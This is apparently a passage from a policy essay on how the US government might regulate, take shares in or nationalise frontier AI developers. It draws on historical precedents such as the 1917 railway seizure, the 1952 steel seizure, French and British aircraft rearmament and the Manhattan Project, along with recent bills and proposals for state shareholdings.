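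One reply is that the rules could apply only above a high level of capability, so that start-ups would be exempt until they neared the frontier. The waiting period would also set the leader back most. A 90-day wait would use up half of a six-month lead over a rival that does not yet have a model strong enough to trigger the rule. If METR is right that Anthropic's models are already speeding up its research, the wait would be a poor way for Anthropic to entrench itself. This answers only part of the objection. Companies would still know more than the officials overseeing them, and evaluators who work inside a laboratory may come to share its outlook or hope for a job there.

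Competition with China is a harder problem for the plan than capture, because American law cannot make Chinese developers wait. Three waits of 75 days would add up to more than seven months, about the average lead that Epoch AI measured. Less of that lead would be lost if American companies used the time for other useful work, or if Chinese developers learn much of what they know from American models and would therefore slow down too. Still, any such law probably needs either a comfortable lead or some agreement with China.

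The new Congress, which meets in January 2027, will be friendlier to regulation than the last one. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast and favours strong AI rules, reports that Democrats will have at least 250 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. He also cites polling in which four in five Americans, including almost 80 percent of Republicans, want AI safety rules even if they slow development.

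| Hurdle | Votes needed | Republicans needed if every Democrat agrees |
|---|---|---|
| Ending debate in the Senate | 60 | 4 |
| Overriding a veto in the Senate | 67 | 11 |
| Overriding a veto in the House | 290 | 40 |

Congress looks able to pass binding rules, since Republican senators such as Josh Hawley and John Kennedy have pushed for action on AI. The main obstacle is a veto from Trump, who opposes such rules and the slower pace that Amodei wants. Wiblin sees four ways to make progress despite this. Congress could pass measures popular enough to survive a veto, such as requiring developers to protect their models from Chinese theft. It could attach other measures to the annual defence bill, which presidents are reluctant to block. Senators could hold up nominees for AI posts, and committees could make company staff answer questions under oath. Wiblin doubts that these steps together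 would slow the race, and expects stronger rules to win a two-thirds majority only after a shocking AI incident.

Congress may find it easier to enlarge the executive's power over AI developers than to set rules for how the executive uses it, because members of both parties want tighter controls on China and the president would not veto a law he wants. The Remote Access Security Act would give the Commerce Department clear authority over the remote use of controlled technology, much like the authority Lutnick claimed in June. If the bill has not passed by January, Congress will have to start again.

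## Government shareholdings in AI companies

In June 2026 the Commerce Department decided who could use Anthropic's best model, although the government owned no part of the company. Owning shares would not have made that easier, but it would have given the government part of Anthropic's profits and, if the holding were large enough, the power to choose who runs the company.

### What shares give a government

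Shareholders earn money from dividends, if the company pays any, or by selling their shares at a profit. They can usually also vote to elect directors and approve mergers. The directors and the managers they appoint, not the shareholders, decide which model to train and when to release it. Shareholders in a listed company mostly see only public information. A large investor in a private company can bargain for regular reports, and a director sees nearly everything.

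A shareholder with most of the votes can replace the directors, and so can control almost everything else the company does. A smaller shareholder may have a seat on the board, but the other directors can outvote its representative. A veto comes from the company's charter or a contract, so it does not depend on the size of the holding.

A large shareholding does not always carry many votes. Musk holds most of the votes in SpaceX, so he could outvote a government that bought all the other shares. At OpenAI, the non-profit foundation appoints the directors, so other shareholders have little say.

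| | Passive stake | Golden share | Controlling stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Intel, 2025 | U.S. Steel, 2025 | Anglo-Persian Oil, 1914 |
| Size | 9.9% | One share | About 51% |
| Income | In proportion | None | In proportion |
| Choice of directors | None | One | All, though Britain took only two seats |
| Power to stop decisions | Very little | A fixed list | Nearly all |

The government's shares in Intel carry votes. But it has agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters, according to *Understanding Federal Equity Investments in Strategic Companies*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. The stake therefore works much like a non-voting one.

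### Anglo-Persian Oil

Britain bought its controlling stake in the Anglo-Persian Oil Company during a naval arms race with Germany. The Royal Navy was building battleships that burned oil, which made them faster than coal-burning ships, but Britain had plenty of coal and almost no oil. Winston Churchill, the minister in charge of the navy, feared that a few big suppliers, above all Royal Dutch Shell, could dictate prices. Anglo-Persian had oil in what is now Iran and was short of money.

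In May 1914 the government agreed to invest £2.2 million for about 51 percent of the company. Under a separate contract, the company agreed to supply the navy with oil for 20 years. The House of Commons approved the purchase in June by 254 votes to 18, and the bill became law on 10 August, six days after Britain entered the First World War.

The two government directors could veto any decision of the board. The Treasury promised in a letter that they would do so only on matters such as foreign policy and naval supply, and they seem never to have formally used the veto. The shareholding itself mattered more. In 1923 Shell and Burmah Oil, another large shareholder, hired Churchill, who was then out of Parliament, to lobby for a merger with Anglo-Persian. The merger required the government to give up its shares, and the government refused. Britain sold its last shares in the company, by then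 called BP, in 1987.

The contract secured the fuel, and the shares prevented a rival from taking control of the supplier. The US government has less need to hold shares in AI companies for this purpose, because since 1988 the president has had the power to block foreign takeovers that threaten national security.

### U.S. Steel and Intel

Trump used that power as leverage in June 2025, letting Japan's Nippon Steel buy U.S. Steel after the companies gave the government a golden share. The share carries no direct financial stake, as the Cato Institute's *Year America Went Kinda Socialist* points out, but it lets the government veto plant closures, moving production abroad and certain other decisions. That September, U.S. Steel planned to stop processing steel at a plant in Granite City, Illinois, but dropped the plan after Lutnick warned that Trump would block it. The American government thus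 changed a company decision within three months of getting its share, whereas Britain's directors apparently went decades without using their veto.

The Intel deal came two months after the golden share. Trump called for Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign over past ties to China, then met him and asked for a tenth of the company. Trump told reporters that Tan "walked in wanting to keep his job" and "ended up giving us $10 billion" (GBH, 2025). The government got 433.3 million shares, a 9.9 percent stake, at $20.47 each, or about $8.9 billion in total. It used money from grants that it had already awarded to Intel but not yet paid out, so Intel gave up shares for money it had expected to receive as grants.

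Documents from a shareholder lawsuit suggest that Intel had little choice. According to papers prepared for Intel's board and quoted in *USA Inc. could become Nvidia's next big shareholder* (Primack, 2026), a Commerce Department lawyer told the finance chief not to make the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation". The papers also record advice that "rejection will have consequences" and that the board should consider what a friendly administration could do for Intel, "including with customers".

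The government's shares later rose sharply in value, peaking at $61 billion before falling to about $41 billion by October 2026, according to a Wall Street Journal article carried by Mint. That success has made Trump keener on such deals.

Most of the other deals involve suppliers of minerals, chips and energy. The one most like the Anglo-Persian deal is with MP Materials, which runs the only rare earth mine in the United States. The Defense Department took a 15 percent stake and became the largest shareholder. It also agreed to buy all the company's magnets for ten years above a minimum price, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *How the Government Invests*.

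### How many deals there are

The published totals differ because each organisation counts different things at different times. CFR's *Washington’s Growing Portfolio* lists 30 deals worth $26.7 billion. It includes warrants (rights to buy shares later at a set price) and investments by the Development Finance Corporation, the government's development bank. The Cato Institute's *President Trump’s Equity Deals and the Senate Defense Bill* leaves out the development bank's investments and counts each company once, for a total of 41.

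| Source | Count | Value | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSIS | Not given | $10 billion | February 2026; mostly Intel |
| CFR | 30 deals | $26.7 billion | July 2026; includes the development bank |
| Mint | 43 deals | About $30 billion | October 2026; shares or warrants |
| Cato Institute | 41 companies | Not given | Autumn 2026; excludes the development bank |

Timing probably explains much of the gap between the Cato and Council on Foreign Relations counts, since an earlier Cato tally was 31. Of the 41 deals Cato now lists, 15 have closed, four have closed in part, and 22 have only been announced.

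None of the completed deals these sources describe is with a frontier developer. The American figure is still zero by the measure of state ownership introduced earlier.

### Offers, bills and rumours

OpenAI first suggested a government stake in 2025. In April 2026 it proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" that would invest in AI companies and could pay the returns to American households. On 5 June Trump confirmed that officials were discussing the idea. He described "concepts where pieces could be given to the American public" (Deutscher, 2026, *US government could take stakes in major AI companies*).

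Trump's cabinet disagreed about where to put the shares. Semafor's *Trump advisers weigh structure of potential AI stakes* reports that the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, wanted to put them in Trump Accounts, investment accounts for children. Lutnick preferred a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund. Executives at Microsoft and Meta were unenthusiastic about the government taking shares at all.

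On 2 July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had offered the US government a 5 percent stake. The stake would be worth $42.6 billion at OpenAI's March valuation of $852 billion (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government*). The report relied on unnamed sources, described the talks as early, and raised the possibility of similar stakes in other developers. The plan might need an act of Congress.

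The same day, another unnamed source told Reuters that the administration and Anthropic had not discussed a stake. Anthropic declined to comment, according to The Standard's *Trump administration and Anthropic have not discussed the government taking a stake*. Anthropic's published position is more cautious than OpenAI's. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* lists sovereign wealth funds and equity sharing as possible responses to unprecedented unemployment, though the company would let existing savings accounts hold AI shares sooner.

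In October Anthropic promised 5 percent of its shares to a new public benefit fund, which might give money to non-profits or directly to groups of people. The shares would be worth about $70 billion at the company's 1 December value. The fund will be a company wholly owned by Anthropic, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’*, so the government gets no shares or votes. The day after Anthropic's pledge, Musk promised one SpaceX share to every American child. Mother Jones' *One SpaceX share per child* (2026) put the cost at $10.8 billion and dismissed both pledges as a distraction from the lack of regulation.

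Senator Bernie Sanders's American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would impose a one-time 50 percent tax on the largest AI companies, payable in shares. The government would get votes, board seats and the power to block decisions it considers harmful, according to Reason's *No One Can Control the Future*. With exactly half the votes, it could defeat any proposal that needs a majority, but it would need another shareholder's support to pass one. Trump said in June that he and Sanders "aren't that far apart" on the economics. But when TIME asked him in late September whether he would nationalise the frontier developers, he said no. Asked about taking shares in them instead, he answered, "I might", according to Stan (2026) in *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*.

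By November Trump was talking about the government taking a stake in Nvidia, which supplies chips to most of the frontier developers. Officials told Semafor on 1 December that his comments were serious but that he had not raised the idea with the company, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration eyes Nvidia equity stake amid China chip security concerns*. Nvidia has no large unpaid grants that the government could convert into shares, as it did with Intel, but Trump has influence over its chief executive, Jensen Huang, who left in November and got his job back after Trump intervened.

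India's government has given Sarvam, a start-up building models for Indian languages, subsidised access to computing power. *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* (Kalash, 2026) mentions reports that the government might take a small shareholding in return. Sarvam is not a frontier developer, but other governments that provide public compute to companies could also ask for shares in return.

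| Company | Stake | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| U.S. Steel | Golden share | Done, June 2025 |
| Intel | 9.9% | Done, August 2025 |
| OpenAI | 5% | Reported offer; no announced deal |
| Anthropic | None | Unnamed source denied any talks |
| Largest AI companies | 50% | Sanders's proposal; not law |
| Nvidia | No figure | Trump is considering it |
| Sarvam | Small | Reports only |

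### What the public would get

Supporters of government shareholdings argue that AI companies trained their models on everyone's writing and may put many people out of work, so everyone should share in the profits. Kalash adds that the companies have a legitimacy problem, because they ask people to trust them with systems that may affect schools, courts and jobs. A public stake might make that trust easier to earn.

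The sums are modest unless the companies grow a great deal. OpenAI's reported 5 percent comes to about $125 for each American. It might pay nothing for years, since AI developers spend their money on growth. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor that he expects no normal dividends "for a very long time". The government also already taxes corporate profits at 21 percent. A 5 percent owner's share of the 79 cents left from each dollar of profit is about 4 cents, so raising the tax rate on these companies by four points would bring in about the same amount without making the government a shareholder. The advantage of shares over a tax is that they can gain value before a company makes any profit.

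### A regulator that owns shares

In CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*, Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute compares the government to a referee with a stake in the teams. If the government owned 5 percent of OpenAI and a safety rule reduced the company's value by $10 billion, the government's shares would lose $500 million in value. That is a small sum for the government, but officials who boast about their investments may not want to be responsible for a loss. The government would also have a reason to treat OpenAI more leniently than Anthropic.

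Equal stakes in every developer would remove that favouritism, but the government would still have a reason to avoid rules that are costly to developers. It could also turn against newcomers, because their success would reduce the value of its holdings.

Nvidia would be a harder case because the Commerce Department decides which chips it may sell to China, and those decisions move its share price. Trump told CNBC that a stake might expose the government to charges of insider trading. The government already takes a cut of some of Nvidia's sales to China, and a shareholding would give it another reason to allow more sales, even if they helped Chinese developers catch up.

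Kalash proposes putting any government shares in a separate fund with few or no votes, outside the control of the ministries that regulate or buy AI. This would stop officials from using the shares to influence a model's answers. It would do less to prevent the kind of pressure Intel faced, because the government used its other powers to threaten the company before it owned any shares.

### Effects on the number of developers

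A public stake could protect the companies that already lead. *Reason* argues that Facebook once looked so dominant that politicians wanted to treat it as a utility, but the share of American teenagers using it fell from 71 percent in 2014–15 to 32 percent in 2022. Regulating it as a utility might have made its dominance permanent.

The entry condition roughly shows how favouritism would work. Suppose the government accounts for 80 of the 400 in sales in the market with room for four developers, and it buys only from a developer it partly owns. The remaining 320 in sales can support only three developers (√(320/25) ≈ 3.6). In reality, the government buys far too little AI today to have this effect, so favouring its developer in licensing or regulation is probably a bigger danger.

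Sanders's levy could reduce the number of developers further. A one-time tax on existing companies would not change what they have already spent. But if investors in new developers expected another levy to take half their earnings, the condition would become S/(2n²) = F, and the same market would have room for only two developers (√8 ≈ 2.8).

A government stake might also keep a struggling developer in business. OpenAI is still making heavy losses, and a government that had put OpenAI shares in millions of children's accounts would find it hard to let the company collapse. A rescue would keep the number of developers higher for a while, at taxpayers' expense. Kalash wants any deal to rule out an automatic rescue, but a future government could break that promise in a crisis.

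### Race pressure or money

Competition with China explains the mineral deals fairly well. China restricted exports of rare earths in April and October 2025, and the American government then invested more in mining companies. Nine of the first 16 deals that the Council on Foreign Relations tracked were with such companies. Competition with China only partly explains the Intel deal. Intel is the only US-based company that can make advanced chips, and most of the world's supply comes from Taiwan, so a government worried about China had good reason to support it. But the deal gave Intel no money beyond what Congress had already set aside, and Trump has mostly talked about the profit.

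The talks with AI developers show much less sign of race pressure. In an interview with TIME (2026), Trump defended a possible stake in OpenAI or Anthropic by pointing to the $60 billion he believed the government had made on Intel. He also said that America was winning the race and "I want to keep winning", but as an argument against regulation. OpenAI would give its shares away, so it would get political goodwill but no money for chips. A government trying to win a race would want some control over the company's research, or at least a guaranteed supply, as Britain did in 1914.

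Race pressure may still make such deals easier to obtain, because it has given officials powerful threats. Semafor suggested that the export controls on Anthropic could be a step towards public ownership if Trump chose to coerce AI companies. OpenAI had approached the White House about a year before Lutnick sent his letter, so its proposal was not a response to those controls.

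## Seizure of companies and state-run projects

Trump has said he would not nationalise the frontier AI developers, but earlier presidents have taken over private companies, sometimes within days. A government that wants to run an industry can seize companies during an emergency and return them later, take permanent ownership, or start its own project, usually with private companies as contractors.

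### The American railways, 1917–1920

When the United States entered the First World War in April 1917, 441 companies owned its railways. Their executives set up a board to run the lines as one system, which worked for a few months. But by early November, more than 180,000 loaded freight cars were stuck at East Coast ports, according to Financial History (2024). The board then ordered every railway east of Chicago to pool its locomotives, cars and terminals. A week later, federal regulators told Congress that voluntary measures could never do enough. They advised it either to suspend most antitrust law for the railways or to let the government take them over.

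In *Government Assumption of Control of Transportation Systems* (1917), President Woodrow Wilson explained why the executives had failed. Sending freight by the best route shifted income from one company to another, and the board had no power to compensate the companies that lost out. Several railways had already lost money by following its orders. *Transportation*, a study published by the National Bureau of Economic Research, adds that there was serious doubt about whether pooling broke antitrust law.

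Wilson signed the order on 26 December and took possession at noon two days later. He could act fast because Congress had given him the power 16 months earlier, before the country was at war. His treasury secretary, William McAdoo, ran the system through the railways' own managers and told them to stop working for their separate companies.

After the government seized the railways, the U.S. Congress passed the Federal Control Act (1918). The act offered each railway a yearly payment of up to its average operating income over the three years to June 1917, or roughly $900 million across the industry. A company that wanted more could go to a board of referees and then to court. The act also obliged the government to return the railways in good repair within 21 months of a peace treaty.

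The government returned the railways to their companies on 1 March 1920. Time later reported an official estimate that the government had lost $1.12 billion in 26 months of running them, and another $536 million by guaranteeing the companies' earnings for the next six months. The combined loss was about a tenth of the railways' value. Martorelli (2024) calls the experiment reasonably successful but controversial.

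In July 1918 the U.S. Congress let Wilson take over telephone and telegraph companies too. An owner who thought the president's price was too low received 75 percent of it and could sue for the rest. The Communications Act still has a similar compensation rule for "wire communication" facilities that a president takes over during a war or the threat of one. Nobody has tested whether a data centre that runs a chatbot would count as one.

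### The steel seizure of 1952

In August 1950, two months into the Korean War, Harry Truman seized the railways to prevent a strike. His order, *Possession, Control, and Operation of Certain Railroads* (1950), took effect two days after he signed it. He relied on the same 1916 law that Wilson had used.

On 8 April 1952, hours before a strike that he feared would cut off weapons for the Korean War, Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills. The companies' presidents kept running them on the government's behalf. This time Truman had no statute to rely on, so he claimed the power as president and commander-in-chief.

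The Supreme Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three on 2 June, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Justice Hugo Black wrote that a president's power must come from an act of Congress or the constitution, and that neither authorised the seizure. In 1947 Congress had considered letting presidents seize companies during labour disputes and had decided against it. Justice Robert Jackson added a test that courts still use. Under it, a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised the action, doubtful when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the president defies its wishes. The companies took back their mills, and the workers went on strike for 53 days.

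*Youngstown* limits a president acting alone, but Congress can still authorise a seizure. No existing law lets a president simply take over an AI company. The closest may be a 1948 law on military service that lets the president seize the plant of a company that refuses a compulsory order for the armed forces. It covers "articles or materials", and a developer would argue that a model is neither. Congress let the Defense Production Act's seizure powers lapse in 1953, so a president would struggle to use that act to take ownership.

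### French and British rearmament

When France and Britain began to rearm against Germany in the mid-1930s, both had aircraft industries made up of many private companies. Only France nationalised most of its aircraft makers.

France's decision to nationalise arms companies had as much to do with domestic politics as with the threat from Germany. The Popular Front, an alliance of left-wing parties, had promised to nationalise the arms industry, partly because many of its voters believed that arms makers encouraged wars and profited from them. It won the election of May 1936, and about a week later a wave of strikes began at an aircraft factory. The law of 11 August 1936 let the government take over all or part of an arms company and pay its owners.

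By the spring of 1937 France's air minister, Pierre Cot, had combined most of the country's aircraft factories into six regional companies, each majority-owned by the state. He kept several former owners, including Marcel Bloch and Henri Potez, as managers. The two main engine makers stayed private. Most of the nationalised companies never returned to private ownership in their original form, and their successors eventually became part of Airbus.

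Britain's air ministry kept buying from private companies. From 1936 it also paid for "shadow factories", which the government owned and car makers such as Austin and Rover ran for a fee. Because the government owned these plants, it could quickly replace a manager that failed. The car maker Morris ran a huge new plant at Castle Bromwich, but by May 1940 it had not delivered any Spitfire fighters. The government handed the plant to Vickers, an aircraft company, within days. Britain nationalised one large aircraft maker, Short Brothers, but only in 1943, after years of disappointing output.

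Paul Kennedy's *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers* (1987) gives the number of aircraft that each country built:

| Year | France | Britain | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1936 | 890 | 1,877 | 5,112 |
| 1937 | 743 | 2,153 | 5,606 |
| 1938 | 1,382 | 2,827 | 5,235 |
| 1939 | 3,163 | 7,940 | 8,295 |

French output fell by about a sixth in 1937, the year of the reorganisation, while British output rose by about the same proportion. Over the three years to 1939, though, growth was similar, at 3.6-fold in France and 4.2-fold in Britain. Nationalisation probably explains only part of the 1937 fall, because the French government ordered few aircraft before 1938 and had just cut the working week to 40 hours. The reorganised companies could expand quickly once the orders came, but France had little time left to use what they built.

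### The Manhattan Project

Nobody was making atomic bombs before the Manhattan Project, so the US government had no existing industry to take over. American and British scientists feared that Germany would build a bomb first. Franklin Roosevelt approved a full-scale effort in June 1942, the army took charge that summer, and the first test followed in July 1945. The project cost about $2 billion, most of which Congress approved without knowing what it was for.

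The US government owned the Manhattan Project's plants and decided what they made, but contractors did most of the work. DuPont designed, built and ran the plutonium reactors at Hanford in Washington state. It accepted a fee of one dollar on top of its costs, because critics had accused it of profiteering in the First World War. Union Carbide and a subsidiary of Eastman Kodak ran uranium plants in Tennessee, and the University of California managed the Los Alamos laboratory.

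Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946, a year after the war ended. It created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission and made the government the sole owner of material that could fuel a bomb and of nearly all the plants able to produce it. Under the act, information about making atomic weapons was secret as soon as it existed. The act also cancelled patents on these weapons, though the commission could compensate the inventors.

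Contractors continued to run the sites under the new law. General Electric replaced DuPont at Hanford, Union Carbide kept working in Tennessee, and the University of California ran Los Alamos on its own until 2006. Congress began to loosen the monopoly in 1954, when it allowed companies to build and own nuclear power reactors, and it allowed them to own the fuel ten years later.

In the terms used for AI, the government had control of research, custody of the bombs and authority over their use. It left hiring, engineering and daily management to organisations that already knew how to do them.

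### What separates the cases

| Case | War | Had private coordination failed? | Was the state the main buyer? | Did the government favour public ownership? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US railways | Yes | Yes | No | No | Seized, then returned |
| US steel | In Korea | Yes, over wages | No | No | Seized, then lost in court |
| French aircraft | Threat of one | Partly | Yes | Yes | Permanent state ownership |
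| British aircraft | Threat of one | Partly | Yes | No | Private companies, some state-owned plants |
| Atomic bomb | Yes | No industry existed | Yes | No | State project with contractors |

France and Britain faced the same arms race, so the race alone can't explain why only France nationalised. The clearest difference is that French voters had just elected a government that wanted public ownership anyway. France's aircraft makers were also smaller and less modern, which gave the government a stronger practical reason to reorganise them. In the United States, war seems to have mattered more than ideology. Wilson was not enthusiastic about state ownership and stressed that private management had been tried first.

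None of these conditions clearly holds for American AI in late 2026. The country is not fighting a world war, the government buys a small fraction of what the developers sell, and the president says he doesn't want to own them. Coordination is the condition most likely to change. If the developers agreed to slow down together, as several of their leaders now want, some would lose more than others, and antitrust law might forbid the agreement. The railways had both problems in 1917. A government that thought the slowdown was essential might then take control of the developers to impose it.

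The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* lists four other events that could push the United States towards a takeover. A model might cross a widely recognised danger threshold, officials might learn too late about a major training run, the armed forces might come to depend on frontier models, or China might make a breakthrough. Each is a reason for more state control, but only a very severe one would make officials want ownership as well.

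### The price of a takeover

The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property for public use without "just compensation", which courts usually define as what a willing buyer would pay a willing seller. Courts also tend to ignore any fall in price that the planned takeover caused, so officials couldn't frighten investors and then buy cheaply.

In June, Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires* (2026) put the combined value of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX at close to $4 trillion. The latest figures are slightly higher. The American defence budget is roughly $1 trillion a year.

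| Company | Rough value | Years of defence spending |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $1.4 trillion | 1.4 |
| OpenAI | $0.85–1.25 trillion | 0.9–1.3 |
| SpaceX, including rockets | $1.8 trillion | 1.8 |
| All three | $4.1–4.5 trillion | 4.1–4.5 |

Buying Anthropic and OpenAI would cost at least $2.25 trillion, and Google DeepMind would add an unknown amount. The government could borrow the money. At 4 percent, interest on $2.25 trillion would be about $90 billion a year, or 9 percent of the defence budget. The government would also own two companies with large and growing revenues. The price would therefore not necessarily stop a government that believed its survival was at stake, but Congress would have to approve a larger sum than it has ever spent on buying companies.

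Temporary seizure should be cheaper, but the railway formula would not work. Anthropic lost money in most of the past three years, so a payment based on its average operating income would be zero. The 1918 act let the president agree a different sum when a railway's recent earnings were plainly an unfair basis for payment, and a court would surely want one here. In *Kimball Laundry Co. v. United States* (1949), the Supreme Court held that the army had to pay for the customers a laundry lost while the army used its plant. If the government owed investors a 7 percent yearly return on Anthropic's value, the rent would be about $98 billion a year.

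A government might want only a copy of a model's weights. The US Supreme Court ruled in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can be property, so the US government would probably have to pay for the weights too. But the payment might be a small fraction of the company's price, because the company would keep its own copy and newer models would soon make the old one less valuable. Having the copy would give the government no control over the company's later models.

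### Staff, foreign investors and computing power

AI researchers can join a competitor within weeks, and no American law could force them to stay, whereas railway managers in 1917 had few other places to go. Most American civil servants can't earn a salary much above $200,000, while leading researchers make millions.

A government that nationalises a company can lose its best staff. In 1944 Britain paid £135,500 to nationalise Power Jets, the small company that Frank Whittle set up to develop the jet engine, then barred it from building engines so that it would not compete with private manufacturers. Whittle and many of his best engineers resigned in 1946. An American government taking over an AI developer could avoid some resignations by copying Los Alamos and leaving a university or company as the employer, so that civil service pay limits don't apply. It would still lose people who refuse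 to do military work and foreign researchers who can't get a security clearance.

Foreign investors would be entitled to payment, because the Supreme Court held in *Russian Volunteer Fleet v. United States* (1931) that the Fifth Amendment also protects citizens of friendly countries. OpenAI has Emirati investors, and Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, GIC, has invested in Anthropic. Singapore's trade agreement with the United States also lets investors take a dispute over a seizure to international arbitration. Lost investment may eventually cost the United States more than these payments, because foreign funds would be slower to invest in the next American developer if they thought the government might take it.

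Taking over a developer would not give the government all the computing power the developer uses. Anthropic rents most of its chips from companies such as SpaceX, Google and Amazon. The government would need those companies to keep supplying chips willingly, or it would have to order them to do so or take over their data centres as well. Taking over the data centres would bring some of the world's most valuable companies into the dispute.

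The Cairo Review expects cloud companies to have growing influence over which models developers can release, because they host the models and can see how people use them. It cites reports that Amazon's cloud division warned officials about Fable 5 in June. A government can get a good deal of information and leverage from a few cloud companies without owning any developer. The Cairo Review considers nationalisation less likely than an arrangement like the defence industry's, in which companies stay privately owned, do secret work for the government and give the state priority in a crisis.

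### The call for a new Manhattan Project

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made its top recommendation a "Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence, as quoted in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025). The commission asked Congress to fund long-term contracts with AI, cloud and data centre companies and to give AI the highest priority for military supplies, but did not propose taking over any developer. It offered little evidence that China was running a similar project.

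Security is probably the best argument for more state involvement. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* cites research by RAND, a think tank that often works for the US government, which found that companies may need government help to stop a determined state from stealing model weights. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) devotes much of its 62 pages to protecting a project's data centres, supply chains and staff, and about a page each to ownership and funding. But a government can guard a private company's data centres, as it already protects some defence contractors, so better security doesn't by itself require a state project.

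Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in early 2026 that it "might be better if building AGI were a government project", though he thought this unlikely on current trends, according to Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry*.

The closest thing to an official response so far is the Genesis Mission, which Trump launched by executive order on 24 November 2025. The order compares the mission to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. It requires the Energy Department to connect its supercomputers and scientific data and use them to train AI models for research in fields such as nuclear fusion, materials and biotechnology. The department had 270 days to show that the system worked on at least one problem. By December 2025 it had signed agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI.

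The Genesis Mission is only loosely comparable to the Manhattan Project. It gives government scientists better tools, but it does not aim to build a general AI before China does. The order that created it provided no new money, and the companies keep their own models, staff and research plans. The government has no more authority over their releases than before.

The Energy Department is also offering land at some of its nuclear sites, including Oak Ridge, for private AI data centres. In Britain's shadow factories, by contrast, the government paid for the plant and could replace the company running it. A government that provides only land has much less power over its tenant, though it could ask for more in the lease.

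### Nationalising companies that fail

The commission wanted to use public money to speed up a race, but others want public ownership because they distrust the companies or want the race to end. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, the journalist Ackerman (2026) compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not control.

In August 2026, the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders made a more conditional case for nationalisation in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*. They argued that the two companies might never make lasting profits, because models are expensive to train and lose their value within months, while Chinese and open-weight competitors give away similar ones. If investors lose faith, Schneier and Sanders want the government to "catch the companies as they fall".

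Schneier and Sanders would split each company in two. The researchers would work in something like a national laboratory under congressional oversight, while local or regional utilities would run the data centres and charge regulated prices. Executives and investors would get no generous payoff, and researchers would accept civil service pay or leave. The new laboratories would stop trying to build artificial general intelligence and concentrate on useful products. They point to public AI laboratories in Switzerland, Spain and Singapore, though none of these is at the frontier.

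If the government waited for a company to fail, it would owe shareholders little or no compensation, because their shares would be worth little or nothing. The United States also has more experience taking over failing companies than seizing healthy ones. The Democracy Collaborative, a left-wing research group, describes a "long and rich tradition" of American nationalisation, especially in crises. Congress created Conrail in 1976 out of several bankrupt railways, and the government took about 61 percent of General Motors in 2009. It sold its stakes in both within a dozen years, at a loss.

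The proposal now looks premature for Anthropic. Investors valued the company at more than $1 trillion in a November share sale, three months after Schneier and Sanders suggested they might reject it. OpenAI is a better candidate for a government purchase because of its losses, but Microsoft or another large shareholder would probably bid first.

If, as the argument assumes, models are interchangeable and free ones are only months behind, the public could use the free ones without the government buying a laboratory. Public ownership makes most sense if free models are no longer released or fall far behind. It would be hard to keep the best researchers on lower pay while any private developer was still hiring. Schneier and Sanders accept that some will leave, but losing too many would leave the government with a much weaker laboratory than the one it rescued.

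### Senator Blackburn's draft

On 18 March 2026 the Republican senator Marsha Blackburn published a draft of the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act. The draft was nearly 300 pages long, according to Roll Call's *AI draft bill would revamp online landscape* (2026), and covered subjects from child safety to copyright. It also mentioned "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for dealing with artificial superintelligence, AI that matches or exceeds people at most mental tasks and might be able to escape human control.

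Neither *Blackburn Releases Discussion Draft of National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) nor the *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section*, both from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office, mentions nationalisation. The phrase had already appeared in the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a bill that Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced in the Senate in September 2025.

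Their bill would require the Energy Department to test advanced models and develop options for Congress, which could include nationalisation if superintelligence "seems likely to arise", but it would not itself nationalise anything. The Cairo Review interprets the phrase in Blackburn's draft as a sign of contingency planning. That seems right, but it also matters that senators from both parties were willing to mention nationalisation in a bill.

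The 2025 bill would also require developers to give the department their code, training data and model weights on request, and would bar them from releasing a model until they complied. Developers that broke these rules would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day. The government could therefore take custody of models and would gain some authority over their release, without buying shares in the companies. Blackburn's draft has similar requirements.

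The Foundation for American Innovation's *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Is a Disaster* (2026) objects that sharing weights with the department would give spies another place to steal them. Hackers broke into the department's systems 159 times between 2010 and 2014, and in July 2025 foreign hackers got into a plant that makes parts for nuclear weapons. The objection is serious if weights are collected in ordinary government offices, but weaker if officials test a model on the developer's own computers, which the bill could have required instead.

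The 2025 bill would also leave out most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, because it applies only to models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train. The energy secretary could propose a new definition of the models covered, but Congress would have to approve it. The bill will lapse in January unless Congress passes it first.

### The case against nationalisation

Adam Thierer set out the free-market case in June for the R Street Institute, a think tank in Washington. He opposes both outright state ownership and what he calls "soft" nationalisation, such as government shareholdings. He argues that nobody knows in advance which ideas or companies will succeed. Several of today's leading developers were unknown a few years ago, and officials choosing which companies to support would probably have missed them. He also thinks the United States would lose its advantage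 over China by copying a more centralised system.

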